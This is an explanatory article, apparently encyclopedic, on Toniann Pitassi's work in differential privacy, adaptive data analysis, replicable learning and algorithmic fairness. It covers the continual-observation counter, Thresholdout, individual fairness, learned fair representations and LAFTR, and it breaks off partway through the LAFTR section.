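# Toniann Pitassi and the formal theory of algorithmic fairness

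## Pitassi's path from proof complexity to privacy and fairness

Toniann Pitassi is a Canadian-American mathematician and computer scientist who works mainly in computational complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or communication a computing problem needs. Since about 2010 she has also co-written papers on the privacy of personal data, the reliability of data analysis, and algorithmic fairness. Algorithmic fairness is the attempt to define mathematically when a computer's decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, treat them fairly.

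Pitassi earned her doctorate at the University of Toronto in 1992 under Stephen Cook, a founder of proof complexity, which studies how long the shortest proof of a true logical statement must be when every step has to follow fixed rules. If every set of rules requires enormously long proofs for some true statements, then P does not equal NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Gormely (2021), in *Vector Faculty Member Toni Pitassi is the recipient of the 2021 EATCS Award*, describes that question as the one goal behind her whole career. "I don't know if it's attainable in my lifetime," she told him. In 1993, she, Paul Beame and Russell Impagliazzo proved an exponential lower bound on the length of certain restricted proofs of the pigeonhole principle (n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n holes). After posts at Pittsburgh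 and Arizona, she joined the Toronto faculty in 2001 and moved to Columbia University in 2021.

Her honours mostly recognise her work in complexity theory. The Association for Computing Machinery made her a Fellow in 2018 for work on computational and proof complexity. The European Association for Theoretical Computer Science gave her its annual award in 2021, and the laudatio from EATCS (2021) is nearly all about proof systems and lifting theorems, which turn a lower bound for a simple model of computation into one for a harder model. Its only sentence on fairness credits her with "novel concepts and solutions based on causal modelling", presumably referring to her papers with David Madras and Elliot Creager, and it does not mention privacy. The National Academy of Sciences elected her in 2022, and its biography also lists differential privacy, adaptive data analysis and fairness among her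 foundational work.

### Differential privacy and the running count

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, is a promise about the output of a computation on personal data. The output should look nearly the same whether or not any one person took part. In the form that Dwork, Naor and colleagues (2010), in *Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation*, use, a randomized procedure K is ε-differentially private if, for every two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and every set S of possible outputs,

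Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[K(D′) ∈ S].

A smaller ε means more privacy. With ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so one person's joining makes any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely. The usual way to meet the condition is to add random noise. If one person can change a total by at most 1, noise from a Laplace distribution (symmetric, with a sharp peak at zero) of scale 1/ε is enough. Privacy losses add up, so two releases with parameters ε₁ and ε₂ together satisfy the definition with parameter ε₁ + ε₂.

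That adding up makes the 2010 problem hard. Pitassi, Dwork, Moni Naor and Guy Rothblum considered a website where people check whether they might have H1N1 flu, and where health officials want a continuously updated count of cases. Earlier work assumed a fixed data set and one release, but here the count comes out repeatedly, and each visitor affects every later count.

*Securing Dynamic Data*, a primer by Henzinger and Safavi, describes two obvious methods. The first adds fresh noise to every published total. Over T time periods, a single visitor can affect T totals, so the noise must have scale T/ε. The second adds noise of scale 1/ε to each period's entry and then sums the noisy entries. A visitor affects only one entry, but the noise in the total grows roughly as the square root of T.

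The better method groups the periods into blocks. For 1,024 periods, the program keeps a sum for every single period, every consecutive pair, every block of four, and so on, doubling up to one block of all 1,024. These sums form a binary tree with 11 levels. An arrival in period 700 falls into exactly one block on each level, so it enters 11 sums, and adding Laplace noise of scale 11/ε to each sum is enough to hide it. To publish the count after period 700, the program writes 700 as 512 + 128 + 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 and adds six noisy sums: periods 1–512, 513–640, 641–672, 673–688, 689–696 and 697–700. The most sums any count needs is ten, for the count after period 1,023.

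With ε = 1 and 1,024 periods, the noise in the published count has a standard deviation of about 1,450 under the first crude method, at most 45 under the second, and at most 49 with the tree. At this length the tree is no better than adding noise to each entry, as the second method does, but it is more accurate over much longer runs. At about a million periods (2²⁰), the standard deviation reaches about 1,450 under the second method and at most about 133 with the tree.

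Dwork and her three coauthors use a slight variant, and a footnote thanks Ilya Mironov, Nissim, Smith and others for suggesting something very close to it after seeing a weaker first version. Chan, Shi and Song (2010) also published a counter whose error grows only as a power of log T. The variant by Dwork and colleagues adds 11 noise terms to each count at 1,024 periods to protect the program's memory as well as its output. Someone who seizes the computer once, with a subpoena for instance, learns almost nothing about any one visit. The privacy notice on the real H1N1 site allowed disclosure when the law required it. Protection against repeated seizures requires more error, on the order of √n for any counter that stays private through n of them.

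Pitassi and her coauthors proved that with probability 1 − β the error stays below 4 · log(1/β) · (log T)^2.5 / ε in all T periods at once. For any single period, it grows only as (log T)^1.5. They also proved that every private counter must have error of at least a constant times log T, even with ε = 1, and they call the remaining gap narrow. These bounds describe growth, and their constants are loose. For T = 1,024, ε = 1 and β = 0.05, the upper bound is more than 3,700, larger than any count that could occur. Even so, Henzinger and Safavi report that real-world systems already run private mechanisms of this continual kind.

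### The reusable holdout

Five years later, methods for protecting privacy turned out to solve a problem in data analysis unrelated to secrecy. Analysts commonly split their data in two, search for patterns in a training set, and test what they find on a holdout set kept out of the search. The first test is sound. But if an analyst changes the model in response to the result and tests it again on the same holdout set, the new model depends partly on chance patterns in that set, and a good score may only mean that the model fits those patterns.

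Part of this is the familiar problem of running many tests. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, recalls a cartoon in which researchers test one colour of jelly bean after another for a link with acne until one colour passes. Statisticians can correct for this when they know the list of tests in advance. When each test depends on the last answer, the possible analyses form a branching tree, because different data could have led the analyst to run different tests. According to Dwork, Feldman and colleagues in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, a sample that grows with log m is enough for m questions fixed beforehand, while the safe approach for adaptive questions is to use fresh data each time, which requires a sample that grows with m.

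*The reusable holdout*, published in *Science* in 2015 by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, addresses this by letting the analyst use the holdout set only through a differentially private algorithm. The six authors, including Pitassi, are listed alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who did what. Say that a question "overfits" if its average over the n holdout records exceeds the true average by more than τ. For a question fixed in advance, a standard inequality shows that the chance of this is at most e^(−2τ²n). Now let the analyst choose the question after seeing ε-private answers. Changing one record multiplies the probability of any particular choice by at most e^ε, and two data sets of size n differ in at most n records, so the data can make any particular choice at most e^(εn) times likelier. The chance of overfitting is therefore at most e^(εn) · e^(−2τ²n). With ε = τ², this is e^(−τ²n),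 which is still tiny for large n. The bound holds however the analyst chooses the question, because anything computed from private answers is itself private. A sharper version of the argument allows ε = τ, which requires far less noise.

The analyst can use the training set freely and gives the algorithm, Thresholdout, a function such as "the share of cases this model classifies correctly". Thresholdout computes its average on the training and holdout sets. If the averages differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the training average, and the analyst learns only that the two averages are close. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average plus Laplace noise and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

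A simulation showed the danger with an analyst working on pure noise. Each half of the data had 10,000 records with 10,000 random attributes, and a coin flip decided each record's label, so no classifier could do better than 50% on new data. The analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign on both halves, chose the 500 with the strongest training correlations, and let them vote. Averaged over 100 runs, the resulting classifier scored over 63% on both the training and holdout sets. When the analyst used the holdout set through Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about 0.04, the threshold, of the true accuracy. In a second simulation, 20 attributes carried a weak signal, and the analyst still found a good classifier through Thresholdout.

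The experiment does not quite test the theorem, though, because Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, used looser settings than the proof requires. They also used Gaussian noise instead of Laplace noise, and their guarantee does not hold for Gaussian noise. With the proof's constants, the stated bound requires a holdout set of about 17 million records for 1,000 questions, an error of 0.1, 95% confidence and a budget of 10. They say they do not intend those constants for direct use.

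Under the theorem, the number of questions can be exponential in n, as long as fewer than roughly n² of them overfit the training set. Without a training set, simple noise can handle about n² adaptive questions. Hardt and Jonathan Ullman, followed by Thomas Steinke and Ullman, proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that no efficient algorithm can handle many more.

### Replicable learning

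In 2022 Pitassi turned to a related problem, that two research teams with equally good data may reach different results. She worked on it with Rex Lei, Jessica Sorrell and Impagliazzo, her co-author from the pigeonhole paper. Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, call an algorithm A ρ-reproducible (the later term is "replicable") if Pr[A(s₁; r) = A(s₂; r)] ≥ 1 − ρ, where s₁ and s₂ are independent samples from one distribution and r is a random string that both runs share, like a random seed in software. The outputs have to be identical, even when the algorithm only estimates an average. To achieve this, both runs round their estimates to a grid whose position r sets at random, so two close estimates usually land on the same point. This increases the data needed by a factor of about 1/ρ², which they proved is unavoidable for such estimates. Later researchers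 proved that an ordinary ("total") class of functions is privately learnable exactly when it is replicably learnable, as Blondal, Hatami and colleagues (2025) recount in *Borsuk-Ulam and Replicable Learning of Large-Margin Halfspaces*. That equivalence ignores computing time. Noivirt, Sorrell and Tsfadia (2026), in *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications*, gave the first fast replicable algorithm for learning parities (whether a hidden subset of bits has an odd sum) over arbitrary distributions, something fast private algorithms could already do. Arora and Zhang (2026), in *Replicable Machine Learning*, found signs of a lasting trade-off, in which their fast replicable methods lose some accuracy and the optimal ones need exponential time.

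### From privacy to fairness

All of this work shares an approach that comes from complexity theory. Pitassi and her coauthors turn an informal concern into a definition precise enough to prove things about. They prefer guarantees that hold against the worst opponent, whether a snoop who knows every other record or an analyst who picks the most misleading next question. Replicability is a partial exception, since it covers only samples from a common distribution. When they find an algorithm, they also ask how far any algorithm could improve on it. The upper and lower bounds match for the n² questions but not for the counter. "Fairness Through Awareness", which Pitassi wrote with Dwork, Hardt, Omer Reingold and Richard Zemel in 2012, applied this approach to decisions about people.

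Those decisions usually come from a classifier, a rule that takes what is known about a person and returns one of a few outcomes, such as "approve" or "refuse". A protected attribute is a trait, such as sex, race or age, that should not unfairly affect the decision. Two definitions of fairness compare the groups defined by such an attribute. Statistical parity (also called demographic parity) requires that each group receive each outcome at the same rate. Equalized odds requires that each group have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. For a loan, a false positive is an approval for someone who would default, and a false negative is a refusal for someone who would repay.

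A made-up lender shows how the two come apart:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Would default | 40 | 70 |
| Approvals among those who would repay | 48 | 24 |
| Approvals among those who would default | 4 | 7 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Approval rate | 52% | 31% |

The lender satisfies equalized odds but fails statistical parity by 21 percentage points. Let p be the share of a group that would repay, t the approval rate among those people, and f the approval rate among the rest. The group's overall approval rate is pt + (1 − p)f. Equalized odds requires t and f to be the same for both groups, so their overall approval rates differ by (p_A − p_B)(t − f), which here is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The difference is zero only if both groups repay at the same rate or if t = f, which means the lender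 approves people who would repay and people who would not equally often.

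## Individual fairness: treating similar people similarly

Statistical parity and equalized odds both compare averages over groups, so a rule can satisfy either one and still treat two nearly identical applicants very differently. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) compare individuals instead. Their definition, now called individual fairness, requires that two people who are similar for the task at hand have similar chances of each outcome.

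The paper was posted in 2011 and published in 2012. It began with "a long and wonderful discussion" with the computer scientist Amos Fiat, whom the five authors thank. Dwork and Reingold worked at Microsoft Research in Silicon Valley, and Hardt, Pitassi and Zemel did part of the work on visits there. As in the holdout paper, the names are listed alphabetically, so their order doesn't show which parts are Pitassi's.

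### The data owner and the vendor

The motivating case came from a *Wall Street Journal* article of August 2010. The tracking network x+1 collected people's browsing history, location and shopping habits and used them to sort people into 66 market segments. One was "White Picket Fences", for people aged 25 to 44 with children, some college education and a median household income just over $50,000. Capital One used the segment to decide which credit card to show a visitor. The worry was steering, the illegal practice of guiding minorities towards worse credit offers.

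Dwork and colleagues divide the work between a trusted data owner, here the tracking network, and an untrusted vendor, here Capital One. The vendor supplies a loss function L(x, a), which gives its loss when person x is assigned outcome a. The data owner then assigns people to outcomes, choosing the fair assignment that minimizes the vendor's loss. The vendor does not have to reveal its market research or motives. If it bases its offers only on each person's assigned outcome, the offers are fair too, because further processing cannot increase the difference between two people's chances.

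Deleting the protected attribute would be a simpler remedy, but other data, such as months of online activity, often reveal it. The paper cites an informal study, known as "Gaydar", that used the sexual preferences of a man's male friends to predict whether he was interested in men.

Ignoring the attribute can also produce bad choices. Suppose that in a protected group S the most talented students go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while outside S the pattern is reversed. A recruiter who doesn't know this and hires finance students will pick the less talented members of S, even when hiring from both groups at the same rate. A fair rule may therefore need to take membership in S into account, which is the "awareness" of the title.

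The recruiter satisfies statistical parity, and the paper gives two more cases in which parity hides unfair treatment. In the first, a vendor deliberately chooses unqualified members of S at the required rate, then cites their poor results as a reason to discriminate. In the second, an advertiser shows a product to equal shares of both groups, but picks the members of S most likely to want it and the non-members least likely to want it. Parity holds for S as a whole but doesn't constrain which members of S see the advertisement, and a click on it strongly suggests that the person belongs to S.

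### The Lipschitz condition

Let d(x, y) be a similarity metric, a number that expresses how different two people are for the task, with 0 meaning no relevant difference. A classifier M gives each person x a probability distribution M(x) over outcomes. It is individually fair if, for every pair of people,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

This is a Lipschitz condition because it limits how much outcomes can differ relative to how much people differ. D is usually the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions P and Q assign to the same event. It equals half the sum of |P(a) − Q(a)| over all outcomes a. With two outcomes, "accept" and "refuse", it is the difference between two people's chances of acceptance.

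Suppose two applicants, x and y, are at distance 0.2, and a vendor expects to gain 3 from accepting x and lose 1 from accepting y. Without the fairness condition, it would always accept x and never y. The condition allows their acceptance probabilities to differ by at most 0.2, so the vendor's best choice is to accept x with certainty and y with probability 0.8, for an expected gain of 2.2. If it instead expects to gain 1 from x and lose 3 from y, its best choice is to accept x with probability 0.2 and never accept y. The vendor's interests determine how high the two probabilities are, but not how much they are allowed to differ.

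The randomness is needed because, if people vary continuously, any rule that gives some applicants a definite yes and the rest a definite no will treat two almost identical applicants differently. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues pointed out in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* (2025) that on such data, the only definite rules that satisfy individual fairness give everyone the same answer.

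To find the best fair rule, the data owner solves an optimization problem. Write μₓ(a) for the probability that person x receives outcome a. The problem is to

minimise the average over all x of Σₐ μₓ(a) L(x, a), subject to D(μₓ, μᵧ) ≤ d(x, y) for all x and y,

where each person's probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1. This is a linear program, because the objective and constraints are linear in the unknown probabilities (after a standard rewriting of the absolute values). Computers can solve it in time polynomial in the number of people and outcomes, although 1,000 people already make 499,500 pairs. A solution always exists, since treating everyone identically satisfies any metric.

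### How far apart two groups can end up

The condition does not directly constrain groups, so Dwork and colleagues asked how much the acceptance rates of two groups S and T can differ under a rule that satisfies it. This difference is limited by the earthmover distance between the groups. Picture each group as a heap of earth with total weight 1, spread evenly over its members. Moving weight w from person x to person y takes w · d(x, y) units of work, and the earthmover distance is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other. If d obeys the triangle inequality and never exceeds 1, the largest possible disparity under total variation distance exactly equals the earthmover distance.

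Half of the proof is short. Let h(x, y) be the weight that the optimal plan moves from x to y, and p(x) the chance that x is accepted. The difference between the groups' acceptance rates is Σ h(x, y)(p(x) − p(y)). Each p(x) − p(y) is at most d(x, y), so the whole sum is at most Σ h(x, y)d(x, y), the total that the optimal plan minimizes.

The other half shows that some fair rule reaches this limit. Finding the most lopsided fair rule means solving a linear program that maximises Σ (S(x) − T(x)) p(x), where S(x) and T(x) are the weights of the two heaps at x, subject to p(x) − p(y) ≤ d(x, y). Every linear program has a dual, a second problem with one variable for each constraint of the first, and when an optimum exists the two have the same optimal value. Here the dual variables are the amounts moved from x to y, and the dual is the earthmover problem. Because distances are capped at 1, the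 values p(x) fit between 0 and 1, as probabilities must.

The paper's loan example, scaled to 1,000 people, has two clusters. People within a cluster are very similar, and the clusters are far apart.

| | Low-credit cluster | High-credit cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Group S (100 people) | 90 | 10 |
| Group T (900 people) | 90 | 810 |

The low-credit cluster holds 90% of S and 10% of T, so turning one group's distribution into the other's means moving 80% of the weight across the gap between clusters. Ignoring the small distances within clusters, the earthmover distance is 0.8 times the gap. If the gap is 1, a lender may show its better offer to everyone in the high-credit cluster and nobody else, so 90% of T and 10% of S see it. If the gap is 0.25, the rates at which the two groups see the offer can differ by at most 20 percentage points.

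A large gap makes abuse possible. A lender that wants to avoid S could show the low-credit cluster an insulting advertisement instead of an ordinary one. The advertisement would drive away 90% of S and only 10% of T, but the lender would pass the test because everyone in the cluster sees the same advertisement.

Requiring statistical parity as well prevents this, but then credit can have no effect on anyone's offer. Suppose people in the low-credit cluster see the better offer with probability p and those in the high-credit cluster with probability q. The rate of better offers is 0.9p + 0.1q for S and 0.1p + 0.9q for T, and these are equal only if p = q.

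### Fair affirmative action

For groups that differ this much, Dwork and colleagues propose keeping parity and enforcing the Lipschitz condition within each group, but relaxing it between them. They call this "fair affirmative action". The data owner first matches each member of S to a probability distribution over members of T. The matching must spread S evenly over T and give similar members of S similar distributions, with the lowest total distance possible. The data owner then solves the linear program for T alone, with a loss function that also counts the members of S matched to each person. Each member of S receives the outcome of a member of T drawn at random from their distribution.

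In the loan example with a gap of 1, the ten high-credit members of S match with high-credit members of T. Each low-credit member of S matches with a low-credit member of T with probability 1/9 and a high-credit one with probability 8/9. Parity holds, and the ten strongest applicants in S keep their advantage over the other 90, so a vendor can't meet the quota by favouring the weakest. But a low-credit member of S now usually gets the offer meant for high-credit people, while a low-credit member of T may not. The paper bounds this unevenness. Each member of S has a largest amount by which the rule breaks the condition against anyone in T, and the average of these amounts is at most the average distance between matched people.

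The paper also suggests adjusting the metric. If unequal schooling has held back members of S, the strongest of them may be more comparable to the strongest of T than their scores indicate. Correcting the metric for this may make individual and group fairness agree. Binns (2019) goes further in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, arguing that the two do not fundamentally conflict.

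### Privacy as a special case

Differential privacy is the same condition applied to databases instead of people. Here d(x, y) is ε times the number of records in which databases x and y differ, and D is the logarithm of the largest ratio between any outcome's probabilities under two distributions. For databases that differ in one record, the Lipschitz condition then limits that ratio to e^ε, which is the definition of ε-differential privacy.

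This let the five authors use a privacy tool, the exponential mechanism of Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar. It replaces each person x with a random stand-in y, chosen with probability proportional to e^(−d(x, y)/2), so closer stand-ins are more likely. (The paper omits the ½, but without it the mechanism in general guarantees only a bound of 2d(x, y). The correction changes only constants.) The loss is the average distance between people and their stand-ins.

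That loss stays below a constant if people are not packed too closely together and the metric has bounded doubling dimension. The doubling dimension is the smallest k such that 2^k balls of half the radius can cover any ball, and it is roughly the number of independent ways in which people differ. In the proof, the constant grows at least exponentially with k. Dwork and colleagues also constructed metrics of dimension proportional to k on which every rule that satisfies the condition, with the same D as for privacy, loses at least a constant times k. So in the worst case, fair rules lose more accuracy as the metric takes more traits into account. They left the gap between the linear lower bound and the exponential upper bound open.

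### Where the metric comes from

The framework requires a similarity metric, d, and Dwork and colleagues call justifying its availability "one of the most challenging aspects of our framework". They expected a regulator to impose a metric or a civil rights organization to propose one, and they wanted it to be public and open to revision. They noted that lenders and colleges already use rough metrics, such as credit scores and combinations of grades and test results. But such metrics can perpetuate past discrimination, as Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018) observe of credit scores in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*.

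One way to obtain the similarity metric is to ask people. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, assumes a fair-minded "arbiter" who can recognize similarity without being able to define it. The method relies on asking whether a is closer to b or to c, because the arbiter finds this easier than putting a number on a distance. It also allows the metric to underestimate distances, since this only makes the fairness condition stricter.

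The method picks a representative person r and uses easy questions to sort everyone else by distance from r. It then uses a few hard questions to get numerical distances along the sorted list, and fills in the rest. By the triangle inequality, the difference between two people's distances from r never exceeds the distance between them, so it can safely replace the real metric. Sorting 1,000 people this way takes on the order of 10,000 easy questions. The number of hard questions grows only with the larger of log N and 1/α, where N is the number of people and α is the allowed error. However, two very different people who are equally far from r appear identical, so the vendor must treat them alike. Adding more representatives reduces this problem.

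Ilvento assumes a single arbiter, or several who always agree. A small study suggests that real people won't. In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2019), Jung, Kearns and colleagues showed each of 43 undergraduates 50 random pairs of criminal defendants from Florida records used to study the COMPAS risk score. They asked which pairs a fair predictor of reoffending should treat equally. They then trained a classifier for each student, using the answers directly as fairness constraints rather than learning a metric from them. When they allowed predictions for a chosen pair to differ by up to 0.3, classifiers for students who had picked about 16 pairs differed in error by nearly 8 percentage points. The full range of error was from 32%, with no fairness constraints, to 50%, the error rate of guessing. Some of the difference between students may come from which pairs each happened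 to see. When all 1,432 constraints were pooled, the algorithm could match the unconstrained accuracy by violating roughly a quarter of them. The students had no stake in the decisions, and Jung and colleagues caution against drawing policy conclusions from their answers.

*Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (Olson, Deng and colleagues, 2026) allows the judges to make mistakes. In its model, if the squared distances from a to b and from a to c differ by 1, a judge picks the person closer to a about 73% of the time. Given enough such answers, the paper's algorithm provably recovers a metric that weights and combines people's features. Classifiers trained on the recovered metric scored within 1% of their fairness under the true one. However, the "true" metrics were random and the answers were simulated from the same model, so the experiments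 test the algorithm but not whether human judgments fit the model.

### Weaker guarantees that need less

Even with a perfect metric, a rule that is fair to everyone in a training set may be unfair to newcomers. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, therefore allow a small fraction α of pairs to violate the condition, and allow a small slack γ in the rest:

Pr[ |h(x) − h(x′)| > d(x, x′) + γ ] ≤ α,

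where h(x) is the chance that x receives the positive outcome and x and x′ are random members of the population. With enough data, a rule from a suitably simple class that meets this test on the sample will nearly meet it on the population. They also showed why some relaxation is needed. Under mild cryptographic assumptions, there is a task with a simple rule that is perfectly fair and perfectly accurate, yet any efficient learner that insists on perfect fairness does hardly better than guessing. An efficient learner for the relaxed version succeeds.

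The relaxed version no longer protects each individual. With α = 0.01, a rule could mistreat 0.5% of the population (5,000 people in a country of a million) relative to everyone else, because pairs involving those people make up just under 1% of all pairs.

Kim and colleagues, who include Reingold from the original five, drop the assumption that the metric is known. They ask experts for the distance between a modest number of random pairs, and require fairness on average over each set of pairs S in a large collection C:

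average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over S ≤ average of d(x, x′) over S, plus τ,

where f is the prediction and τ a small tolerance. If every set contains at least a fraction γ of the pairs, the number of expert answers needed grows roughly as log|C| / (γτ²). Squaring the number of sets only doubles the logarithm, so C can include every set that, say, a short decision tree can pick out. That matters because if C contained only comparisons between whole racial groups, a lender could still treat creditworthy members of one group worse than bad risks in another. They also proved that the logarithm is unavoidable, since any method that uses substantially fewer answers makes nearly useless predictions. And for the computation to be fast, the sets in C must themselves be learnable.

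These methods apply to one decision rule at a time. Suppose two lenders independently use the rule from the earlier example, which accepts x with probability 0.2 and never accepts y. Each lender is fair if x and y are at distance 0.2, but x has a 36% chance of getting at least one loan and y has no chance. Cynthia Dwork and Christina Ilvento studied such combinations in *Fairness Under Composition* (2018).

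### Does similar treatment define fairness?

Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, argues that individual fairness would not be a definition of fairness even with a good metric. A college that rejects every applicant treats similar people similarly, and so does a court system that raises everyone's risk score by the same unjustified amount. Dwork and her coauthors knew that a rule that treats everyone the same always meets the condition, and they relied on the vendor's interests to select a better rule. But a vendor's interests need not match those of the applicants, so the objection holds. The condition limits differences in treatment but doesn't rule out treatment that is equally bad for everyone.

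He also doubts that human arbiters can supply the metric, because people's errors are often systematic. This is a serious problem for methods that learn from noisy answers. Collecting more answers averages out random mistakes, but if most arbiters share a bias, the algorithm learns that bias more precisely.

His other two objections concern the metric itself. For example, deciding that family wealth is irrelevant to college admission is already a moral judgment about fairness, so the metric presupposes what the definition was supposed to explain. Ben-David and colleagues similarly write that the definition "outsources" the problem to the similarity function. The original paper more or less concedes this by leaving the metric to society. Fleisher adds that some values have no common scale. Suppose a committee cannot choose between two very different candidates, and still cannot choose after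 one improves slightly. The candidates were then not simply equal, and he concludes that no single number can express how similar they are. This objection seems less damaging in practice, since institutions routinely put numbers on such comparisons, but it undercuts the idea that the metric expresses a ground truth. Fleisher would keep individual fairness as one tool among several.

Ben-David and colleagues identify an advantage of individual fairness over group definitions in that two people are enough to prove a violation. A rejected applicant can point to a friend from the same school who had lower grades and got in. But the condition is symmetric, so it doesn't identify which of the two was treated unfairly. They propose that any such definition should rank the outcomes to make this clear. Jung and colleagues had already built such a ranking into their framework, which lets a judge require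 that one person do at least as well as another.

Researchers are still working around the missing metric. *FairExpand* (2025) deals with networks in which similarity is known for only some pairs, and *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) lists recent methods that certify individual fairness in deep neural networks. Such a certificate is only as good as the metric it uses. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) uses Euclidean distance "for simplicity" but acknowledges that choosing a metric requires deep knowledge of the case. Olson and colleagues write that the difficulty of obtaining a metric has prevented widespread adoption of individual fairness. In *Equitable Evaluation via Elicitation* (2026), Du, Dwork and colleagues grant that finding one "can be problematic", though they cite progress. Their system, which interviews job-seekers about their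 skills, does not use a similarity metric but keeps its errors nearly uncorrelated with personality traits.

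## Fair representations: removing group membership from the data

The linear program in "Fairness Through Awareness" must be given a similarity metric, and it assigns outcomes only to a fixed list of people, with no rule for anyone new. "Learning Fair Representations" (Zemel, Wu et al., 2013), which Pitassi and Dwork coauthored, tried to remove both limitations by learning from data. The data owner recodes each person's record and gives the vendor only the recoded version, called a fair representation. This version should keep as much useful information as possible while hiding whether the person belongs to the protected group.

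### Recoding people as prototypes

The first plan was to train two models against each other, one predicting the outcome from the recoded data and the other trying to recover the protected attribute. That training was unstable, according to Pitassi and Zemel (2019), in *Approaches to Fair Classification*, a lecture for a Toronto course. The published method is simpler. It learns a set of K prototypes, which are imaginary people v₁, …, v_K described by the same attributes as real ones, and assigns person x to prototype k with probability

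P(Z = k | x) = exp(−d(x, v_k)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(x, vⱼ)).

Here Z is the assigned prototype and d is a squared distance with a learned weight on each attribute. With only two prototypes, at distances 1 and 2, a person is assigned to the nearer one 73% of the time. The formula resembles the exponential mechanism in the 2012 paper, except that the program learns the prototypes and the distance.

Training minimises L = A_z·L_z + A_x·L_x + A_y·L_y, where the three A's are weights that the designer chooses:

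- **Parity:** L_z = Σₖ |Mₖ⁺ − Mₖ⁻|, where Mₖ⁺ and Mₖ⁻ are the average probabilities of prototype k inside and outside the protected group.
- **Reconstruction:** L_x = Σₙ (xₙ − x̂ₙ)², where x̂ₙ is the average of the prototypes, weighted by person n's probabilities.
- **Accuracy:** L_y = −Σₙ [yₙ log ŷₙ + (1 − yₙ) log(1 − ŷₙ)], where yₙ is the true outcome. The prediction ŷₙ is Σₖ P(Z = k | xₙ)wₖ, and wₖ is a learned chance of the positive outcome for prototype k.

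If L_z is zero, both groups have the same average prediction, because ŷₙ is a weighted sum of the probabilities that L_z equalises.

The attribute weights in d can differ between groups, which suits cases like that of the engineering and finance students, where the signs of talent also differ. In census data with sex as the protected attribute, the weights for men and women differed most on "never married". Such weights partly replace the missing metric, but L does not enforce the Lipschitz condition. The method only encourages individual fairness, by giving similar codes to people in the same group with similar records.

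Zemel and colleagues tested it on three data sets:

| Data set | People | Outcome to predict | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | Good or bad credit | Age |
| Adult (US census) | 45,222 | Income over $50,000 | Sex |
| Heritage Health | 147,473 | Any days in hospital that year | Age over 65 |

They compared it with ordinary logistic regression, a version that penalises bias, and a method that changes some training labels to equalise the groups. Their method reached very low disparity on all three data sets while keeping fairly high accuracy. Its predictions for each person were also the most consistent with those for that person's nearest neighbours. But the consistency score is based on neighbours in the original data, which again assumes a similarity metric, and a classifier that treats everyone identically gets a perfect score.

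On the Adult test data, the probability of drawing any given prototype differed between men and women by at most 0.0027. With ten prototypes, for example, a vendor who saw only each person's prototype could create a disparity of at most 1.35 percentage points. The recoded data could also be used to predict age. A linear classifier using them lost less than 7% in accuracy compared with one using the original data, and its disparity between men and women fell by more than 97%.

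Zemel and colleagues argue that any classification algorithm is fair when applied to such a representation. This holds if the vendor receives a randomly drawn prototype, but in the age test the classifier received each person's full list of probabilities. Suppose everyone in group A has probabilities (0.5, 0.5), while half of group B has (0.9, 0.1) and the other half (0.1, 0.9). The group averages are identical, so L_z is zero, but a vendor who accepts anyone with either probability above 0.8 accepts all of B and none of A. Equal averages do protect against linear classifiers like the one in the test.

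The International Conference on Machine Learning gave the paper its 2023 *Test-of-Time Award* for helping to create the subfield of machine-learning fairness and for introducing a broader community to group and individual fairness. The paper identified two problems for later work. Its prototypes were a limited way to encode the data, and its goal of parity made little sense when the true outcome differed between groups.

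### LAFTR: training against an adversary

Harrison Edwards and Amos Storkey returned to the adversarial approach in 2015, using neural networks and aiming for statistical parity. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018), by David Madras, Elliot Creager, Pitassi and Zemel, extended the approach to equalized odds and gave a guarantee for any classifier a vendor might build. Their method is known as LAFTR.

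Madras and Creager were doctoral students at Toronto, and records differ on whether Pitassi co-supervised them. Columbia University's *Current Graduate Students*, an undated list of Pitassi's students, includes both and marks each "joint with Richard Zemel". Madras's own page at the University of Toronto names only Zemel as his supervisor, as does Creager's thesis, *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023). Creager next thanks Pitassi for showing him "the value of clearly articulating technical assumptions at the outset of a project". He then thanks David Duvenaud for "rounding out" his thesis committee, which suggests that Pitassi was also on it.

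LAFTR has four parts, all of them neural networks. An encoder f turns a person's record x, with protected attribute a, into a list of numbers z. A classifier g predicts the outcome y from z, a decoder k reconstructs x from z and a, and an adversary h guesses a from z. The combined objective is

L = α·L_C(g(z), y) + β·L_Dec(k(z, a), x) + γ·L_Adv(h(z), a).

L_C and L_Dec measure the errors of the classifier and decoder, L_Adv is the adversary's score, and α, β and γ are their weights. Training alternates between adjusting the encoder, classifier and decoder to reduce L and adjusting the adversary to increase it. The classifier represents a vendor who cares only about accuracy, and the adversary represents one who wants to discriminate.

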